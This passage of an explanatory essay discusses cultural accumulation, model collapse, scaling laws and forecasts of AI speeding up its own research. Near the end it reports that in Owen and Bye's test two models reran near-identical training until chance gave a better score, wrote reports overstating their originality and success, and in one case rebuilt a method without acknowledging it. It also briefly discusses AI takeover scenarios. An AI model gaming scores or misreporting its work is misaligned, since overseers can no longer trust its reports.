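Fidelity also depends on what individuals pass on. Montrey and Shultz (2010), in *Evolution of Social Learning Strategies*, simulated a grid of 2,304 agents that had to work out which of four places was most likely to have plenty of food. The best place had it 55% of the time and each of the others 15%. All agents were born with the same prior, which gave each place a 25% chance of being the best. Each new generation learned from the previous one in one of three ways:

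| What a new agent learns from | Long-run belief in the right place |
|---|---|
| Where its predecessors searched | 25%, the same as the prior |
| Where its predecessors searched, plus one observation of its own | 37% |
| Both of these, plus its predecessors' beliefs as its own prior | Almost 100% |

Agents that only watched others lost what the first generation had observed, because each new agent combined a noisy sample of behaviour with the same innate prior. Agents that also observed the world once did better, but each generation still knew only about as much as an agent that had made a single observation. Knowledge accumulated only when agents inherited their predecessors' beliefs and their confidence in them, which people can pass on through explanation. When all three types competed, evolution usually favoured the agents that passed on beliefs. When the best place changed very often,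 it favoured agents that copied behaviour and made one fresh observation, because inherited confidence made agents slow to notice the change.

Written records let people copy almost perfectly. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* studied contests in which entrants could see and reuse each other's submitted code. Entrants mostly copied the best program available and changed a little of it. Half of all entries were more than 90% similar to the leading entry at the time, and only 3.8% consisted of at least half new lines.

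Faithful copying can leave agents with too little reason to improve behaviours themselves. In Miu and colleagues' second tournament, agents could also spend a round refining a behaviour they knew, which raised its payoff, and any agent that copied the behaviour got the improved version. In 60% of the simulations where agents could refine, at least one behaviour reached the maximum level of refinement. But the programs that refined most tended to do badly, because they gave up rounds of earning to make improvements that others could copy in one round.

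Refining also became less worthwhile as payoffs grew. If a behaviour earns 20 points a round and refining it adds 1, the agent needs 20 rounds to recover the 20 points it gave up to refine. If the behaviour already earns 100, the agent needs 100 rounds, twice the average lifetime. The best strategies therefore refined only under restricted conditions. Once payoffs were high everywhere, an agent that copied once and never learned again could outcompete most strategies that refined.

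Miu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why cumulative culture is rare in animals, and why people often copy things without understanding them. The explanation is plausible, but they assumed in their simulations that refinement always improves a behaviour. They also left out patents, cooperation between inventors and the combination of old ideas into new ones, all of which change what an inventor can gain.

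### Cultural accumulation in artificial agents

Artificial agents can learn to copy without being programmed to. Bhoopchand and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, used reinforcement learning to train agents in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which differed between tasks. Sometimes an expert was there to follow, but it could disappear partway through. The trained agents followed the expert and kept to its route after it disappeared. They could also follow a human player, although their training used no human data.

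Those agents learned what the expert knew but did not build on it. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook and colleagues (2024) had each generation of agents learn beside the previous one while also exploring for itself. Over the generations, these agents outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This worked whether agents learned in context or by changing their weights. It required a balance between copying and exploring, because an agent that can always follow a good predecessor has no reason to learn to find anything better.

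Agents built on language models can pass on knowledge more directly, by saving solutions as text for other models to use. As with the code in the programming contests, an agent can copy this text exactly, including any mistakes and outdated information.

People can now copy from AI systems as well. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) adapts Rogers's model by letting people learn either from the environment or from an AI system that reflects the population's average knowledge at the previous step. If such a system does no checking of its own, the arithmetic above suggests that people could check less because its answers take little effort to get, leaving the system with less current knowledge to learn from. The arithmetic does not apply in the same way to a system that can run experiments or consult fresh data, because such a system is closer to an individual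 learner.

### Models trained on the output of other models

A model that trains only on text from an earlier model is a pure copier. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of ordinary text. A sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it. If the next model learns its vocabulary only from that sample, it cannot produce the missing word, and neither can any model that learns only from its output. Each generation can lose more rare words while keeping the common ones, so the text becomes more uniform.

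In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one. The models got worse, losing rare material first, a process the researchers called model collapse. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in every round.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally throw away old data. The effect of keeping it is easy to calculate for a model that only estimates an average. Let v be the variance of the error from estimating the average with one batch of data. If each generation trains only on a new batch from its predecessor, every generation adds another v, so after n generations the variance is n × v. If each generation instead trains on all the batches so far, including the real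 one, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data and adds only v/n². The total is then

v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds 1.65v, however many generations there are. After 100 generations, the model that discards old data has a variance of 100v. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same pattern for linear regression, and found that accumulating data also prevented collapse in language models.

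Developers can also check model-generated text before they train on it, for example by keeping only programs that pass their tests. The same filtering made copying successful in the tournament, and it can make the selected output better than the model's average output.

Keeping the original data protects a model from its predecessors' errors, but not from changes in the world, because someone has to observe a change before any model can copy the observation.

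## Is learning limited by the learner or by the world?

Copying can only pass on what someone has already observed, but two learners can get very different amounts of knowledge from the same observation. Researchers disagree about which matters more for the speed of learning. On the internal account, speed depends mainly on the optimisation inside the learner, so a learner with a larger brain or model, a better learning algorithm or more time to think will learn far more from the same data. On the external account, it depends mainly on data, feedback and accumulated culture, and a better learner soon runs out of things to learn from them.

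Hardly anyone thinks learning is limited only by the learner or only by the world, since a learner needs both a way to learn and something to learn from. People disagree about what would happen if one improved and the other stayed the same. The answer affects how fast AI could progress if AI systems began to improve their own learning methods.

### The case for the learner

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good drew the best-known conclusion from the internal account. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". It would be fast only if the machines could make most of the improvements by thinking, without waiting for new observations.

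In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people greatly underestimate how much a learner could get from a little data. He thought that a perfect Bayesian reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible theory of gravity by the third frame. A single frame can contain millions of bits, while picking one theory out of a million equally likely ones takes only about 20 bits.

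A learner can produce a hypothesis by thinking, but to choose between two hypotheses it needs an observation for which they predict different results. For an apple near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is about a nanometre, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would consider Einstein's theory, and the video could not take it much further.

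Children are better evidence for the internal account. They master language from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model trains on, so a learner can clearly get much more out of each word. But children also have other senses and an inherited brain, so we can't tell how much of the gap a better algorithm could close.

### The case for the world

The essay *Limits to Learning* starts from a puzzle about humans. Crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes are on very different branches of the tree of life, yet all have reached roughly similar limits of intelligence. Humans have gone far beyond those limits, even though they are genetically very close to other apes.

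*Limits to Learning* takes its explanation from *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Humans depend on cumulative culture, so each person starts from what earlier generations discovered. Most of what a chimpanzee learns is lost when it dies, while a human's discoveries can survive if somebody copies them. The essay also claims that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none", and that what sets humans apart is an inherited drive to imitate.

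On this view, imitation quickly brings a learner up to the level of the surrounding culture. After that, there is nothing left to copy, and progress again depends on slow trial and error, in which most new ideas fail. This is also the essay's explanation for why child prodigies rarely contribute much as adults. They reach that level at 15 instead of 25, but getting beyond it is just as hard for them.

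Several of the essay's examples are ideas that seem obvious only to people who grew up with them. Any child can learn to count to 100, but hardly anyone would invent a counting system alone. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years, although these made arithmetic awkward and had no zero. Arctic explorers starved because they did not know how the Inuit hunted, dressed and built shelters. Even the moon landings, which seem far from any earlier human experience, came after astronauts had trained in simulators and engineers had learned from many failed rockets.

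The essay finds the same limit in artificial networks. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to measurements, that describe how a language model's prediction error falls as its size and training data increase. *Limits to Learning* treats size as a measure of how much a model thinks and data as a measure of how much it has observed. A larger model gets more from the same data, but with diminishing returns, so adding data soon helps more than adding size. The author asks readers whether they would prefer an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next 50 years.

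AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, started with no human games and within days surpassed what people had learned about Go over centuries. It learned by playing against itself, which gave it almost unlimited data, so the size of its network was the only practical limit on its learning. People designed Go, and a computer can simulate the game perfectly, but nobody can simulate the whole world that way.

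The essay concludes that a sudden AI takeover is very unlikely. Nobody has ever taken over the world, so an AI could not learn how from existing data. It would have to learn by trying and failing, and people would notice. An AI that rewrote its own code would also have to use trial and error, and its errors might destroy it. The author still considers AI dangerous. Many agents that run part of the economy could slowly build up their own culture, until people depended on them too much to switch them off.

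### Is the learner really irrelevant?

A commenter on the essay objected that some people are much better than others at copying ideas and applying them in new ways, and that how fast someone learns is part of what intelligence means. The commenter agreed that Einstein could not have discovered general relativity 1,000 years earlier, but doubted that any other university graduate of his time could have done it. On prodigies, the commenter argued that most people who play sport never win an Olympic medal, yet nobody concludes from this that talent is unimportant.

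The author replied that if Einstein had died as a baby, someone else would probably have made a similar discovery a few years earlier or later. John von Neumann, perhaps the quickest mathematician of the twentieth century, did not find the Higgs boson or cure his own cancer. A child with an IQ of 200 who grew up without human contact would not invent language or even a hand axe.

These replies show that talented people achieve little without culture, but they don't show that culture would produce the same results with any learner. People also have brains of similar size and speed, so we can infer little from the differences between them about a learner with a thousand times the computing power.

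Another commenter asked whether there is an upper limit to how well a chimpanzee could read and write. The author thought there must be, but estimated that it was high. ChatGPT had something like 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters, while a human brain has about 100 trillion synapses and a chimpanzee's about a third of that. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, a chimpanzee's brain could hold ChatGPT's command of language many times over, and the obstacle would be finding a way to train it.

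That missing piece is a property of the learner, though. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, exposed to the same language as a child, and none learned it as a child does. If an inherited drive to imitate explains the difference, then a difference between the learners determined how much they could learn from the same surroundings. By the definitions used here, a bias about how to learn is innate knowledge. So although Henrich's account is good evidence that individuals depend on culture, it does little to show that all learners would make equal use of it.

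### Does human evolution predict a sudden jump?

Pope used a similar view of culture to reject the researcher Nate Soares's prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. People who expect this often point to human evolution, since our ancestors went from stone tools to spacecraft with little genetic change.

Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to culture beginning to preserve what each generation learned, most of which had previously been lost at death. A training run has no such loss to eliminate, and the text a language model learns from already contains much of human culture.

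There is still waste after training, however, because most deployed models keep nothing in their weights from the work they do. Thousands of copies can each solve the same problem and then lose the solution. If developers found a reliable way to combine what all the copies learn, AI could make the kind of jump that Pope attributes to culture. Pope also accepted two other routes to sudden progress. AI systems might speed up AI research, or they might collect their own training data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than people do. His argument therefore removes one reason to expect a jump, but it doesn't show that there won't be one.

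In *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, Raj (2012) also argues against rapid self-improvement, but he attributes the limit to the learner. He proposes that an agent can learn a set of goals efficiently only if it starts with the right building blocks, which he calls microconcepts. An agent that lacks some of them has to find them by blind search, because it cannot know in advance which changes to itself will help.

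Raj estimates how long that search would take for an agent that learns as well as a person. He assumes the agent needs 400 million bits of built-in information, close to some estimates of the useful content of the human genome. Each generation tests about a billion variants and finds 30 more of the right bits, so the search takes about 13 million generations. Testing a variant means letting it learn, which takes longer as the agents improve, up to 25 years for the finished agent. At an average of about 12 years per test, the search takes about 170 million years.

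The figure depends on blind search, but gradient descent is not blind, and modern training runs set billions of parameters within months. Raj also considers only agents that learn without a teacher, whereas language models learn from text that people wrote. His principles are unproven hypotheses, but they illustrate that someone can believe the learner matters most and still expect it to improve slowly.

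### Slow institutions and slow experience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a broader argument for limits outside the learner in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Better AI methods have to become useful products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Each step can only happen so fast. A developer needs a great deal of driving to learn how a self-driving car handles rare accidents, and a hospital can't safely skip the trials of a new treatment, however capable the software that proposed it.

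Someone who holds the internal account can accept these limits but reply that they are weakest in AI research. An AI company can use its newest model the day training finishes, and it can test a new learning algorithm on a computer without a regulator's approval. Progress could then be fast in AI laboratories even if it is slow in hospitals.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives evidence that even this kind of research is hard to automate. It points out that most tests of AI agents as researchers use narrow tasks with easily verified answers. In two case studies of more open questions, agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally studied those questions rejected both results.

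In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) accept that data is the bottleneck but are more optimistic about what follows. In their view, AI systems have already used most of the best human data, and imitating people cannot take them far beyond what people know. They argue that future agents should therefore learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable results in the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal human proofs, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Sutton's big world argument implies that an agent would never run out of such experience.

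Experience does not turn into knowledge by itself, though. As with the silent lock, a better prior can replace an enormous amount of trial and error, and in today's language models most of that prior comes from human text. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the world also limits learning, since a new drug still has to go through trials that take time, however good its designer is. They suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's improvement of itself.

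### What a scaling law can and can't limit

The scaling-law argument is the most precise part of the external case, so we can test it with numbers. A common form of the law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the model's average error when it predicts new text, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trained on. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every word of a text. Researchers estimate E and the other constants (A, B, a and b) by fitting the formula to many training runs.

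Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. They also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their constants give these errors for Chinchilla and three alternatives:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Total error |
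|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.16 | 1.85 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.86 |
| Unlimited | 14 trillion | 0 | 0.09 | 1.78 |

An infinitely large model trained on the same text as Chinchilla would do only about as well as Chinchilla trained on ten times as much. The data term in the loss stays the same as the model grows, and halving it takes about 12 times as much data. For a developer who can only make the model larger, *Limits to Learning* is right that data sets a limit.

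But the constants describe a particular kind of network trained on ordinary text by a particular method. A better method could have different constants. Halving B alone would have the same effect as the twelvefold increase in data, and raising b from 0.28 to 0.30 would have the same effect as using about seven times as much data. The formula doesn't show whether such methods exist, so it cannot establish the essay's claim that data limits learning "no matter its substrate".

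Researchers do find better methods. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* describes a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. In October 2024, a new optimiser called Muon cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. This saving came from a change in how the network learned, though we can't convert it directly into a new value of B or b because it is measured in time.

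The formula also leaves out thinking after training. A model has the same N and D whether it works on a problem for an hour or answers at once. Average error on text is also a poor guide to which problems a model can solve. A slightly lower error might come from slightly better guesses about thousands of names, or from the ability to follow a proof.

### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

Thinking can best replace observation in mathematics, because a proof needs no new facts about the physical world. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for some 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI estimated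 that a customer would have paid $15 million for the same work.

That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent, done in less than four days. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

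The result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the external account. The agents collected no data from the world, yet they solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. *Limits to Learning* made an exception for Go because self-play provides unlimited data. That exception now extends to all of mathematics, because a proof checker does something similar there.

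The agents still depended on human culture. They used a strategy called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed and almost nobody else was using. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already applied it to the related Euler equations, and OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours of major results. In a statement on X quoted by Live Science, OpenAI denied that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

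The agents also worked as a group, each sending about 270 messages on average, so they could build on each other's partial results as members of a culture do. This fits the essay's claim that groups learn more effectively than individuals, though the essay did not predict that such a group could do so much work in a few days. In November, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another problem of this kind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

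### An enzyme that still needs a laboratory

In biology, a computer can sometimes do the search but not the final check. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how Anthropic had about 950 Claude agents search a DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, the agents picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual version of the enzyme. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool.

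Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. The next steps were slower. Human researchers had to run laboratory experiments, which confirmed that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*. In October, nobody knew what the system does in nature or whether it could edit genes.

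More agents could have searched the database faster, but the sequences alone did not reveal the enzyme's function. Perhaps a much better learner could have predicted the function from the sequences, as an expert can often guess what a machine does from its parts. Someone would still have had to test the prediction, since several functions might fit the same sequence.

The finding may not have been new either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who used Claude extensively during his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes essentially the same system. If he is right, a person had already found the pattern, so the agents' advantage was speed.

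### When the feedback was there and the learner fell short

AI research lies between these cases. A computer can run the experiments, but each one takes time and expensive hardware. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen it. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to develop its own method, without internet access.

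GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, or 35% on a measure that ignored how much its method slowed training. Even this small gain seems to have come from older methods it had already learned. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote reports that made their methods look more original and successful than they were.

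The agents' failure is evidence for the internal account. They had a clear score, thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and much of the published knowledge that the human researchers had. People had made better use of the same feedback. A strong external account does not easily explain why so much feedback produced so little.

Culture also helped. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Owen and Bye were finishing the study, and their newer training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it, but its version fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave it up after several bad results. Both models still lacked some of the skill needed to make the method work.

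The test covered only one invention, which may have been unusually easy or hard to find. Owen and Bye also note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

### Forecasts of AI that improves itself

If the internal account is right about AI research, better models should already be speeding up the development of their successors. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for this effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

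Five days later, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, used this estimate in a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters calculate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its previous rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would choose it without any human researchers over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

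They reached the 2027 date in several ways:

| Basis of the forecast | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in research judgement continues at the same rate | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of their productivity keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic keeps automating its research tasks at the recent pace | Late 2027 |
| Each gain in general ability speeds up research more than the last | July or December 2027 |
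| The group's full model, restricted to cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods rely on the same recent data from one company. Lifland and colleagues also warn that their quick analysis may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

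METR's estimate is itself uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where the internal account already does best. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra also wants far more and better evidence.

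The figures may contain a hint of an external limit. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet overall progress had only about doubled. Suppose a share s of the time behind each advance goes to experiments that AI can't speed up, and everything else becomes 12 times as fast. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/12).

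This equals 1.7 if s is 55%. Even infinitely productive researchers could then raise the factor only to 1.8, and the intelligence explosion would stall. But the productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them. If the true figure is 3 instead of 12, s is only 38% and progress could become 2.6 times as fast.

The share s can also change. A researcher with better judgement runs fewer useless experiments, and a better learning method might need less computing to test. This probably reconciles METR's finding of no significant bottlenecks over the coming year with the gap between 12 and 1.7. The forecast for 2027 requires AI systems to get more out of each experiment, as well as to write code and run experiments faster. In Owen and Bye's test, neither model came close to what people had already found, despite 3,000 hours of GPU time.
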